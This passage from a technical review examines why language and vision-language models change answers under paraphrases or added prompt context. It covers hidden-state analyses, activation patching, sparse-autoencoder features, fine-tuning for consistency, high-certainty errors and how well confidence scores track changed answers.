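Repeated checks may be worse than confidence alone at finding wrong answers. Kalita and Singh compared the model's top probability with a score based on how stable the answer and its confidence were under six small changes to the image. In convolutional networks, the top probability separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.819 for stability, which took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Many of the wrong answers were perfectly stable under these changes. Stability did better when something had artificially raised the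 model's confidence. It scored 0.83 at distinguishing images that an attacker had subtly altered from unaltered ones, while the top probability scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing. It is not yet known whether paraphrase checks on text follow the same pattern.

Kalita and Singh also use their inequality to certify answers that are very unlikely to flip. They apply the six changes to a sample of images, for which they don't need to know the correct answers, and record √2 times the largest displacement for each image. They then set a threshold that this value should exceed for at most about 5% of images. If a new image's margin is above the threshold, they certify its answer without testing any altered versions. In 84 runs, this certified 23% of the images on average, and about 0.02% of all images had a certified answer that flipped.

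The same method could work for paraphrases, but the guarantee would cover only rewordings similar to those in the sample, not wordings deliberately chosen to fool the model. The method could also leave most answers uncertified. For the convolutional networks on one of the image sets, only 1.2% of answers had a margin large enough to be certified.

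## What changes inside a model when a paraphrase changes its answer

Each layer of a language model updates the hidden state, a list of numbers for every token, and the model computes its logits from the last layer's hidden state. A paraphrase might change the answer because the early and middle layers already represent the two wordings differently. Or those layers might represent the wordings almost identically, with later layers turning a tiny difference into a different answer. The 2024 experiment compared only input sentences and output probabilities, so it can't show which explanation is right. Several studies from 2026 measured hidden states, but on exam questions, arithmetic and X-rays rather than entailment.

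### Similar sentences, different outputs

In the experiment by Arakelyan and colleagues, paraphrases that flipped the answer were as close to the originals in embedding space as paraphrases that didn't, but the output probabilities changed much more. The gap was 0.51 in Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.54 in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) statistic.

To calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of label probabilities P and Q, one takes their average M and measures how far each of them lies from it:

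$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\|M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\|M), \qquad D(P\|M)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{m_k}$$

The K–S statistic is the largest gap between the running totals of two probability distributions. Suppose a paraphrase moves the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction from (0.97, 0.03, 0) to (0.18, 0.82, 0). The running totals go from 0.97, 1, 1 to 0.18, 1, 1, so the statistic is 0.79. When probability moves between only two labels, the statistic is the amount that moved. When all three probabilities change, the statistic can depend on the order of the labels, which is arbitrary. The paper's main text doesn't explain how the researchers dealt with this.

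If every flip looked like that example, label spread after a flip would be about right (0.35), but the K–S statistic would be too high. A mixture fits the published averages better. If half the flips went from a probability of 0.99 on the correct label to 0.99 on a wrong one, and half went from 0.55 to 0.55, the averages would be 0.54 for K–S, 0.46 for the divergence and 0.35 for label spread. However, if the published 0.51 is the square root of the divergence, flips that all went from 0.78 to 0.76 would also come close. The published averages therefore don't show whether models often went from near-certainty in the correct label to near-certainty in a wrong one.

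Because the embedding distances were small but the output shifts were large, Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have a limited ability to use syntactic information. The embeddings are weak evidence for this, because sentence embeddings usually come from a separate model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Such embeddings don't show how RoBERTa or DeBERTa encodes a hypothesis, particularly when it reads the hypothesis together with a premise.

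The average cosine distance between a hypothesis and its paraphrase is 0.04, which is not negligible. Two vectors of length 1 at that cosine distance are √0.08 ≈ 0.28 apart, more than a quarter of their length. Cosine distance treats all directions alike, but a classifier's answer depends much more on some directions than on others. A difference of this size could therefore change the answer or have no effect, depending on its direction.

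*PSF-Med* found a relation between embedding distance and changed answers in a much larger set of paraphrases, but it was very weak. The average cosine similarity between medical questions and their paraphrases was 0.966 when the answer changed and 0.969 when it didn't. The type of rewording mattered far more. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6–8% of answers, and rearranging the sentence changed 10–15%. Changing how the question asked whether a finding was present, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", changed 25–35%. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since "any sign" arguably requires less evidence for a yes.

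### Differences that grow in the later layers

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states using 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, in the original wording and in six rewritten versions from an existing collection. Some versions restructure a sentence and others add distracting material. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, then got 193 (8%) of their 2,394 rewrites wrong. Gemma 4 31B got 7% wrong.

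The researchers first tried to predict these flips from the middle of the network. Let δ be the difference between the hidden states for the rewritten and original questions, measured at the last token of the prompt, halfway through Qwen's 64 layers. Let $m_j$ be the correct answer's original lead over option j, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of that lead, which describes how it responds to small changes in the hidden state. If the later layers responded in a straight line, the new lead and the share of the lead that the rewrite removes would be

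$$\hat m_j = m_j + g_j^{\top}\delta, \qquad R=\max_j \frac{-g_j^{\top}\delta}{m_j}$$

An R above 1 predicts that the paraphrase will change the model's answer. The table compares R with other predictors on questions and types of paraphrase that the researchers did not use to fit the predictors.

| Predictor of flips in Qwen3-32B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Size of the mid-layer difference | 0.462 |
| Linear mid-layer prediction (R) | 0.683 |
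| Margin on the original question | 0.869 |
| Original margin, size of the mid-layer difference, and its growth by the final layer | 0.907 |

The linear prediction did worse than the original margin, which contains no information about the rewrite. Even its 0.683 may partly reflect the margin, because R has the margin in its denominator. Although 8% of all rewrites flipped the answer, R exceeded 1 for none of the rewrites in five of the six types and for 0.25% in the other. For most flips, then, extending the difference seen halfway through in a straight line would not have overturned the lead.

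Adding the growth of the difference improved the prediction, but some of that improvement is circular. The final hidden state determines the answer, so measuring how far it moved comes close to observing the flip. Measurements from layers before the output are more useful. A predictor that used the original margin, the size of the difference at one layer and its growth by the next measured layer had an AUROC of 0.877 at layer 48, which rose to 0.953 at layer 54 and fell to 0.916 at layer 56. In Gemma, adding growth between layers 38 and 45 of 60 raised AUROC from 0.787 for the margin alone to 0.910. Hu and colleagues chose these ranges using the same questions they tested on, so the peaks are probably somewhat too high.

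Comparing rewrites of the same question holds the original margin constant. For 92 questions, some rewrites made Qwen's answer wrong and others didn't. When one rewrite of each kind was paired, the difference grew more between layers 52 and 54 for the rewrite that caused the error in about 78% of pairs, and it was larger at layer 52 for that rewrite in about 68%. This growth therefore accounts for some of the variation in errors that the original margin doesn't explain.

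Late growth suggests that later layers amplify some differences between wordings and dampen others. But it doesn't prove that the middle layers represented both wordings equally well, because Hu and colleagues took these measurements at the last token. If early layers misrepresented a reworded phrase, the error could stay in the hidden states of that phrase's tokens until attention carried it to the last token many layers later.

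### Changing the hidden state to restore the answer

Hu and colleagues also edited Qwen's hidden states, a method called activation patching, to see which differences affect its answer. They ran the model on rewrites that had caused errors and, at layer 54, moved the last token's hidden state towards its value for the original question. Moving it halfway restored the correct answer in 51% of 187 cases, and moving it all the way did so in 81%.

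The direction of the edit mattered more than its size. In a smaller set of 72 errors, an edit halfway towards the original restored 51% of the correct answers, while random edits of the same size restored 3%. Another test kept the size of the internal difference between original and rewrite fixed and changed only the part of its direction that arose between layers 52 and 54. Using the direction from a successful rewrite of the same question corrected 33 of 44 errors (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. Using directions from failed rewrites made 34% of correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random ones. A large internal difference can therefore be harmless if it doesn't favour a wrong option.

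On a second dataset, ReClor, which tests logical reasoning about short texts, the errors depended on the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen each question with its four options in four different orders. Among questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order in the original wording, 32 rewrites caused an error in at least one order. Of these, 28 caused an error in only one order, and none in all four. A rewrite that made the model thoroughly misunderstand a question should have caused errors in most orders, but a slight misunderstanding that left two options nearly tied could still produce this pattern.

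Some of the MMLU rewrites weren't paraphrases. An AI-assisted check of 100 questions rejected every example of three of the six types because they changed the task. The prediction score still worked well on the rewrites that passed (AUROC 0.953), but only 19 of them had caused errors. For Qwen on ReClor, the score did worse than the original margin alone (0.926 against 0.956, with 15 errors), so growth in the later layers doesn't always improve on the margin.

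Where an edit works also depends on the model. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, gave three smaller models 677 arithmetic problems with either the names changed or the numbers reformatted, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". When the alteration made a correct answer wrong, they copied hidden states from the run on the original problem into the run on the altered one, one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, but only 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The errors in Mistral and Qwen seem to be spread over many layers.

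Han and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to intermediate hidden states to see which token they would produce. In Mistral, the divergence between original and altered problems was about 1.7 times as large for flips as for stable answers at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the final layer. A large ratio at the final layer is unsurprising, since flips end in different answers by definition. The flip rates (29% to 45% of all problems) seem suspiciously high. Faghih and colleagues found that, by majority vote, full rewordings changed only 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers on the same benchmark. Something other than wording, such as errors in extracting the final answer, may have contributed to the higher rates.

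The logit lens shows similar late divergence in an example from *Hallucination-R1* (2026). The correct answer to a question was "Greek", but two paraphrases led the model to answer "film" and "English". Its preferences differed little until the later layers. But the logit lens may miss earlier differences, because middle layers can store information in a form that the output step can't decode.

### A confident answer and a single feature

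A paraphrase can cause a large shift inside a model. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked MedGemma-4B whether a chest X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. For "Is there pleural effusion?", "Yes" led "No" by 8.75 logits, or 99.98% of the probability shared between them. For "Is pleural fluid present?", with the same image, "No" led by 0.625 logits, or 65%. The rewording moved the margin by 9.375 logits, so the model went from strongly favoring "Yes" to weakly favoring "No". A filter that refers a case to a doctor only when the first answer is uncertain would have missed this one.

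To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state h as a combination of a few "features":

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b), \qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f$$

The first step calculates how active each feature is and sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the active features' directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise. The autoencoder used here has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 77 are active for a given token. In the X-ray example, feature 3818 at layer 17, halfway through the network, rose from 0 to 268.

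Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether this feature affected the answer by removing its change from the hidden state for the reworded question. The margin moved from −0.625 to 2.0, which restored "Yes" but recovered only 28% of the shift. Doing the same with ten other features recovered 8% on average. That comparison favors feature 3818 because the researchers chose features that had barely changed, so removing their changes couldn't do much. Features with large changes would have been a better control. Across 158 changed answers, the related *PSF-Med* analysis recovered 45% of the margin on average but fully reversed only 15% of the changes. So this feature has some influence, but most of the changed answers don't depend on it alone.

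It isn't clear what the feature represents, but it seems to respond to some aspect of phrasing that Sadanandan and Behzadan's description doesn't fully capture. They interpret it as distinguishing questions about whether a condition is present from questions about ruling it out, because on a pneumothorax image it was strongly active for the first kind and inactive for the second. But the feature was at 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?", which asks about presence. It was also at 0 for "Is there evidence of mass?" and at 140 for "Can you see a tumor?", though the model gave the same answer to both.

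Fine-tuning reduced the problem considerably. The researchers added trainable weights to layers 15 to 19, about 0.1% of the model's total, and trained them on 500 pairs of questions and paraphrases. The training penalised both wrong answers and differences between the probabilities for the two wordings. When the researchers penalised only the differences, the model became consistent by answering "Yes" to everything, which made its answers useless.

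| Test set of 158 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a changed answer | 23 (14.6%) | 7 (4.4%) |
| Average change in margin | 1.63 logits | 0.33 logits |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |

The shifts became much smaller. A proportional shrinking of every margin can't alone explain this, because it would have left all the answers unchanged. On X-rays from another hospital, the share of questions whose answer changed fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%.

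Training layers 0 to 10 instead reduced the average change in margin by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19 and 63% for layers 25 to 33. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that changes to early layers stop the sensitivity from developing. The result is consistent with the sensitivity starting in the early layers but doesn't prove it. Changing an early layer also changes the input to every later one, so training the early layers could compensate for a fault in the later ones.

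### Missing knowledge, unreliable use or surface cues

There are at least three accounts of how a model could represent entailment and still change its answer. It may lack the relevant knowledge, for example that beads of perspiration are sweat, and have been right about the original wording by luck or by a shortcut. It may represent the relation between the sentences but use it unreliably. Or its answer may depend on surface cues, such as particular words or sentence forms that often accompany a label. The accounts make different predictions:

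| Account | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Errors on the same inference in most wordings, and no trace of the correct relation in the hidden states |
| Unreliable use | The correct relation still present in the hidden states after a flip, and errors that come and go with irrelevant details |
| Surface cues | Flips that follow particular words or constructions, and answers that stay the same when the words remain but the meaning changes |

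Missing knowledge is most plausible as an explanation for ANLI, where the 2024 classifiers were often no better than chance. It is less plausible for MultiNLI, because the classifiers had labelled each paraphrase as equivalent to the original hypothesis before they changed their answers. Unless word overlap produced those labels, the classifiers can't have changed their answers because they didn't know a synonym. RoBERTa would also have corrected many of its ParaNLU errors if the wording had been different, which is further evidence against missing knowledge.

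The clearest example of a model using a correct internal value unreliably is a counting task in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026). Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when the correct count was 10, but answered 10 when the instruction used the phrase "how many". According to the logit lens, the hidden state entering layer 26, a late layer, favoured 10 in both cases. This result comes from one small model on one task, and with another wording the model answered 10 even though the state entering that layer favoured 8.

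Patching is limited evidence that a model has the knowledge but uses it unreliably. Hu and colleagues and Han and colleagues restored answers by copying information from the model's run on the original question. That shows where the information can still affect the answer, but not that the model had it while reading the paraphrase. The medical fine-tuning is more suggestive. If 500 pairs were enough to make the answers much more consistent without raising accuracy on the main test set, the training probably changed how the model used its existing medical knowledge rather than adding much to it. It could equally have taught the model to ignore a misleading cue.

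Most of the evidence that NLI models rely on surface cues comes from older models. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier findings that NLI models struggle when single words change, including work by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020). That paper's findings were mixed, as its title indicates: neural NLI models "partially embed theories of lexical entailment and negation". *UnNatural Language Inference* showed that such models often accept sentences with their words scrambled, as we would expect if they relied on surface cues. Neither paper tested current large models, and a model could rely on cues for some examples and on meaning for others.

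More recent evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on wrong ones. A probe separated the two copies' hidden states almost perfectly on the original questions, but on paraphrases its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing. Zolfaghari concludes that the probe had learned a pattern tied to surface wording. But in four of the five models, the same kind of probe scored above 0.99 on a different set of exam questions, which share even less wording with the originals than the paraphrases do. Something else about the paraphrase test may therefore have caused the failure. The study also doesn't concern entailment.

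Consistent answers across paraphrases don't rule out reliance on surface cues. In *PSF-Med*, the medical model MedGemma-27B changed its answer to 9% of questions about the presence of a finding when they were paraphrased, compared with 18% for MedGemma-4B. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model gave the same answer 85% of the time and the smaller one 66%. Some of the larger model's stability may therefore come from relying little on the image. An NLI classifier that relied mostly on individual words could be stable for a similar reason.

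A probe on the 2024 classifiers would test the accounts more directly. Researchers could train it to predict the correct label from the middle layers across many wordings, then apply it to paraphrases that flipped the answer. If it still predicted the correct label, the information would have been present but unused by the later layers. If it failed on the paraphrases but worked on the original wordings, the paraphrases had already changed the representation by the middle layers. The test would need scrambled sentences as a control, because a probe can learn surface cues as easily as the classifier can.

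## Wrong answers given with high certainty after a harmless change of prompt

A model can answer a question correctly six times, then get it wrong with more than 90% confidence because the prompt now begins with a child asking for help. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of errors on questions that models had seemed to know, and found that the models made a substantial minority of them with high certainty. This is consistent with the average drop in confidence in the 2024 experiment, since confidence can fall on average while some wrong answers are still given with high certainty.

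### How the researchers collected the errors

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions with short answers. The main tests used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each as a base model (trained only to continue text) and in an instruction-tuned version (trained further to act as an assistant). For each model, the procedure was:

1. Show the model three example questions with answers, then ask the new question six times. One reply uses the most probable token at every step, and the other five involve some randomness. Keep the question only if all six replies match the dataset's answer exactly.
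2. Put a short context before the question, with one example instead of three. In one context, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test, and Bob, the weaker student, will answer.
3. Record an error if the correct answer doesn't appear in the model's first ten tokens.
4. Discard doubtful errors, such as synonyms and near-identical spellings. This removed between 10% and 45% of them.

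The contexts made few answers wrong. With the child's request, Mistral gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 correct ones on TriviaQA. Across all models, datasets and contexts, the error rate ranged from about 2% to 20%.

The first step is supposed to show that the model knows the answer, but a model can pass it while unsure. The random replies used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two options. If a model gives a right answer 70% probability and a wrong one 30%, each random reply is right about 84% of the time, so all five are right about 43% of the time.

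### Three measures of certainty

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways. One is the probability of the answer's first token, skipping filler such as "The answer is". Another is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, which resembles the margin but uses probabilities instead of logits.

The third is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It addresses a problem with open questions, where a model can spread its probability over several wordings of one answer and look uncertain when it isn't. The model generates several answers, here ten at temperature 1 and one at 0.1. A DeBERTa classifier then groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy is calculated over groups instead of wordings:

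$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p(c_i \mid x)\,\ln p(c_i \mid x)$$

where $p(c_i \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c_i$, given the prompt $x$. Suppose a model, asked who published a Harry Potter book, gives probabilities of 0.45 to "J.K. Rowling", 0.30 to "Rowling", 0.20 to "Joanne Rowling" and 0.05 to "Scholastic". The entropy over the four wordings is 1.19. Grouping the three names for Rowling leaves probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and a semantic entropy of only 0.20. The model is unsure how to write the name but fairly sure of the person, who is the wrong answer.

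The paper's formula gives every group equal weight, which would make a 90–10 split look less certain (1.20) than an even split (0.69). But the paper also reports values of 0.14 and 0.23 for individual errors, which that formula can't produce if the group probabilities add up to one, so the code probably uses the standard weighting.

To decide which answers count as certain, the researchers chose the threshold that best separates errors from correct answers:

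$$T^* = \arg\min_t\,\bigl[\,\#\{\text{errors with certainty above } t\} + \#\{\text{correct answers with certainty below } t\}\,\bigr]$$

The threshold for certainty was chosen using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. In their natural proportions, errors are so rare that the best threshold is lower, and more errors would count as certain.

The threshold depends on the model, so an answer can count as "certain" without being nearly certain. For Mistral with the child's request, the probability threshold was 0.5. One of the paper's examples of a certain error, from Gemma, has a first-token probability of only 0.31, although its semantic entropy is zero because all the sampled answers meant the same thing.

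### How many errors were certain

Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers with the child's request. Gemma 2 27B's certainty in its errors was about the same as the 9B version's, or slightly higher.

Some errors above the threshold were almost inevitable, because even the best threshold leaves some errors above it unless certainty separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The share of errors above the threshold therefore shows that certainty is an imperfect guide to correctness, and the probabilities assigned to those errors show how misleading it can be.

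Some of the errors may also be correct answers. At least two of the paper's six examples of high-certainty errors are defensible. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version answered Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake, but the dataset's answer is June Lockhart, from the original series. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, the base Gemma model answered "species richness", which is the standard term, but the dataset's answer is "biodiversity".

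In *HACK*, a follow-up from October 2025, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues checked 40 errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. But they compared the model's answer with the dataset's, which can miss a second correct answer like Molly Parker. Six examples are too few to estimate how common such answers are, but these answers could be over-represented among the certain errors, since we would expect a model to be more certain when its answer is correct.

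### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning greatly raised the probability that Mistral assigned to its wrong answers. About 20% of Mistral-Instruct's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, while about 20% of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5. Simhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama and Gemma. A filter that rejected answers with a probability below 0.5 would stop about four fifths of the base model's errors but far fewer of Mistral-Instruct's.

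The share of errors above each model's own threshold didn't consistently rise, however. On Natural Questions, the follow-up gives these figures for the two versions of Mistral:

| Measure of certainty | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Fewer of the tuned model's errors count as certain by the two token measures, because its threshold can be higher too. Part of the effect of tuning may simply be to raise the probabilities of both right and wrong answers. By semantic entropy, however, more of its errors count as certain, so it isn't clear whether tuning also makes errors harder to separate from correct answers.

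Simhi and colleagues describe the tuned models as less well calibrated, but confident errors alone can't establish that. With the child's request, Mistral-Instruct gave 16,512 correct answers and 1,338 wrong ones on TriviaQA, and about 270 of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. If even half of the correct answers also had a probability that high, about 97% of the answers at that level were right, which would not suggest overconfidence. That figure applies only to questions the model had already answered correctly six times, and accuracy on all questions would be lower.

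### Whether the same errors recur

Llama's high-certainty errors on TriviaQA occurred on the same questions in the child and Alice–Bob contexts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 27.42%, compared with 3.55% for randomly chosen errors. If the two sets are the same size, about 43% of the high-certainty errors in one context were also high-certainty errors in the other, compared with about 7% for randomly chosen errors.

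This is less striking because the researchers found that an equal number of the *least* certain errors also recurred much more often than chance would predict. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, using first-token probability.

| Model | Random errors | Least certain errors | Certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.55% | 17.91% | 27.42% |
| Mistral | 5.11% | 22.55% | 28.21% |
| Gemma | 3.46% | 18.89% | 22.99% |
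| Llama-Instruct | 7.33% | 10.42% | 19.41% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 8.03% | 14.41% | 36.48% |
| Gemma-Instruct | 8.07% | 19.43% | 35.73% |

A model's certainty about a question probably carries over from one context to another, so any group of errors with similar certainty would overlap more than a random group. For the three base models, the least certain errors show 60% to 79% as much overlap above chance as the high-certainty errors, so most of the recurrence isn't specific to high certainty. For the instruction-tuned models, the figure is only 22% to 41%, so their high-certainty errors do seem unusually repeatable.

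Repeatable errors aren't random, but they don't necessarily show that the model failed to use what it knows. A question with two correct answers would produce the same apparent error in both contexts, as would a question that the model can answer after three examples but not after one.

### Results with everyday prompts

The follow-up used 56 prompts, which include the two original contexts but are otherwise more ordinary. Some are simple requests, such as "Please help me with the next questions!" Another tells the model to be a knowledgeable assistant, rely on verifiable facts and avoid speculation, and the remaining 50 are paraphrases of that instruction. The question itself stays the same.

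On average, the models made 9% to 43% of their errors with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. These errors again recurred across prompts more often than random ones. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the average similarity between prompts was 26% to 41% for high-certainty errors and 5% to 14% for random ones. High-certainty errors therefore don't depend on the strange story about Alice and Bob.

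The content of the added text may not be the main cause, though. The follow-up also tried ten prompts that ask for accurate answers, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." These are the shares of known TriviaQA questions that the base models then got wrong:

| Model | Everyday prompts | Prompts asking for accuracy | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.73% | 3.97% | 4.22% |
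| Llama | 5.21% | 5.32% | 6.18% |
| Mistral | 4.94% | 4.94% | 6.38% |

A request for accuracy produced almost as many errors as a story about a weak student who only needs to pass. All of these prompts also used one example instead of three, which could have caused some of the errors in every column. In a separate check that removed the examples, agreement on which questions the models knew was only about 80%. Neither study reports a control with one example and no added text, which would show how many errors the text itself causes.

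The added text seems to matter somewhat, because different types of prompt caused errors on partly different questions. The Jaccard similarity between two types' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.47, which means that two types with the same number of errors shared roughly 45% to 64% of them.

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the models had the knowledge. They calculated the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct answers and for errors, then added it to the hidden states while the model answered, a technique called steering. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. Steering adds no facts about the particular question, so the higher rate on known questions supports the claim that the models had more of the relevant knowledge for them.

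Hidden states also helped detect confident errors. Methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors overall but poorly on confident ones, partly by definition. The gap was much smaller for probes on a middle layer's hidden states. Training the probe on a larger share of confident errors improved the results further, by 1% to 5% over existing methods. The hidden states must therefore contain information about these errors that is missing from the confidence measures.

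### How a lower average can include near-certain errors

In the original study, correct answers were more certain than errors at every threshold, as in the 2024 experiment. A group of errors can have lower average confidence and still include several near-certain ones. In this invented example, a change of prompt makes ten correct answers wrong:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
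|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct answer, before | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Confidence in the wrong answer, after | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Confidence falls by 0.22 on average, and it falls on eight of the ten questions. On questions 5 and 10, however, the model becomes more confident when its answer changes from right to wrong. These two questions make up 20% of the errors, and Mistral-Instruct also gave 20% of wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9.

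A filter that rejects answers below 0.9 would miss both of these errors, and it would also reject five of the original correct answers.

Near-certain errors like these are harder to explain with the margin account because they require large shifts in the logits. Simhi and colleagues didn't report the original confidence for the questions that models got wrong after the prompt changed, so the results don't show how often a confident correct answer became a confident wrong one. They compared errors with correct answers to other questions. Like the published averages from 2024, this comparison can't distinguish a loss of confidence from lower confidence to begin with.

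### How far the results apply to paraphrases

Arakelyan and colleagues reworded the hypothesis while trying to keep its meaning. Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the text around it, which can give the model a legitimate reason to answer differently. In the Alice–Bob story, Bob is the weaker student, most students get at most three of the four questions right, and guessing is better than leaving a blank. A base model continues text, so it might predict a wrong answer because Bob would plausibly give one. The story also contains deliberate spelling mistakes, such as "acheive" and "guss". The child's request has neither problem but still produced confident errors.

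The confidence figures aren't directly comparable either. When an NLI classifier chooses among three labels, a top probability of 0.5 can mean that two are tied. In an open question, a first token with a probability of 0.5 may be far ahead of every alternative, but it may also be the start of several different answers. The high-certainty errors tended to have shorter first tokens, which could fit more than one answer. The researchers couldn't explain why these tokens were shorter.

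Whether such cases count as errors of the same kind depends partly on which prompt researchers treat as the original. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies questions by how a model answers several variants of each. It uses the label "semantic illusion" when the model answers the original incorrectly but at least one variant correctly. If the model answers the original correctly, the question counts as free of hallucination, however the model answers the variants. The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would therefore not count as hallucinations under this classification, unless researchers treated the child's request as the original prompt.

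The medical study by Sadanandan and Behzadan used true paraphrases, but its entropy figures describe the answers before rewording. Questions whose answer later changed had an average entropy 0.17 higher than stable ones. With two possible answers, that gap corresponds to a confidence of 0.94 instead of 0.99, or 0.80 instead of 0.90, so the model could have been quite confident in some of the answers that later changed. Neither this study nor the 2024 one shows how many flipped answers were near-certain, so the 10% to 40% found with added context can't be used as the rate among paraphrase flips.

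*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* compares confidence with accuracy after surface edits to French input text. Among answers that Qwen3-14B gave with 40% to 50% confidence, average confidence was about 46% for both the original and the heavily edited inputs, but accuracy was 50.9% on the originals and 33.6% on the edited versions. In this range, the model went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident.

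## Whether confidence scores register that the answer has changed

Chatbot users usually can't see logits and at most see a score, such as the percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is. If rewording a prompt changes the model's answer from right to wrong, the score helps only if it is lower for the wrong answer. Xia and colleagues tested how scores behave when the wording of prompts and answers varies, and found that most scores barely differ between answers with different meanings. They didn't test answers that changed because of a rewording, but their results give reason to doubt that scores would reveal such changes.

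### Three properties of a confidence score

The study covers ten scoring methods and 11 models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-4o families. It uses 1,000 test questions from each of four factual datasets: SciQ, PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Xia and colleagues measure three properties:

- **Robustness** means that the score stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer doesn't. They keep the question fixed and vary the instructions in ten ways, for example "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
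- **Stability** means that equivalent answers to one prompt get the same score. They sample ten answers, group them by meaning and compare the scores within the largest group.
- **Sensitivity** means that answers with different meanings get different scores.

Robustness and stability are each one minus the average standard deviation of the scores. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so both measures run from 0.5 to 1, and a value of 0.9 is less impressive than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simulation, a scorer that assigned 0 or 1 at random had a stability of 0.72.

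Sensitivity compares the largest group of answers to question i, $A_i$, with the smallest, $B_i$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\,\Delta(A_i,B_i)-\Delta(A_i,A_i)\,\bigr|$$

Here Δ is the average absolute gap between the scores of two groups. If eight sampled answers with the same meaning each score 0.9 and two with a different meaning each score 0.7, the gap is 0.2 between the groups and 0 within the larger group, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

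The formula does not account for which answer has the higher score. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 70B stated a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 in the right answers, "Concave" and "Concave lens". These scores are backwards, but they receive the maximum for both stability and sensitivity.

### Why calibration misses the problem

Another scorer in the simulation shows that a score can do well on the usual tests even if it doesn't depend on the answer. Each of 100,000 questions has a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of its ten answers is correct with probability 1 − d, and the scorer gives all ten that probability as their score. At a difficulty of 0.3, for example, all ten answers score 0.7, and about 70% of such answers are correct.

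This scorer has a calibration error of only 0.01. Its AUROC is 0.83, because correct answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones mostly from hard questions. Among correct answers, a score of s has density 2s, and among wrong answers it has density 2(1 − s), so the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one is

$$\int_0^1 2s\,(2s-s^2)\,ds=\tfrac{5}{6}\approx 0.83$$

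But its sensitivity is zero, since right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

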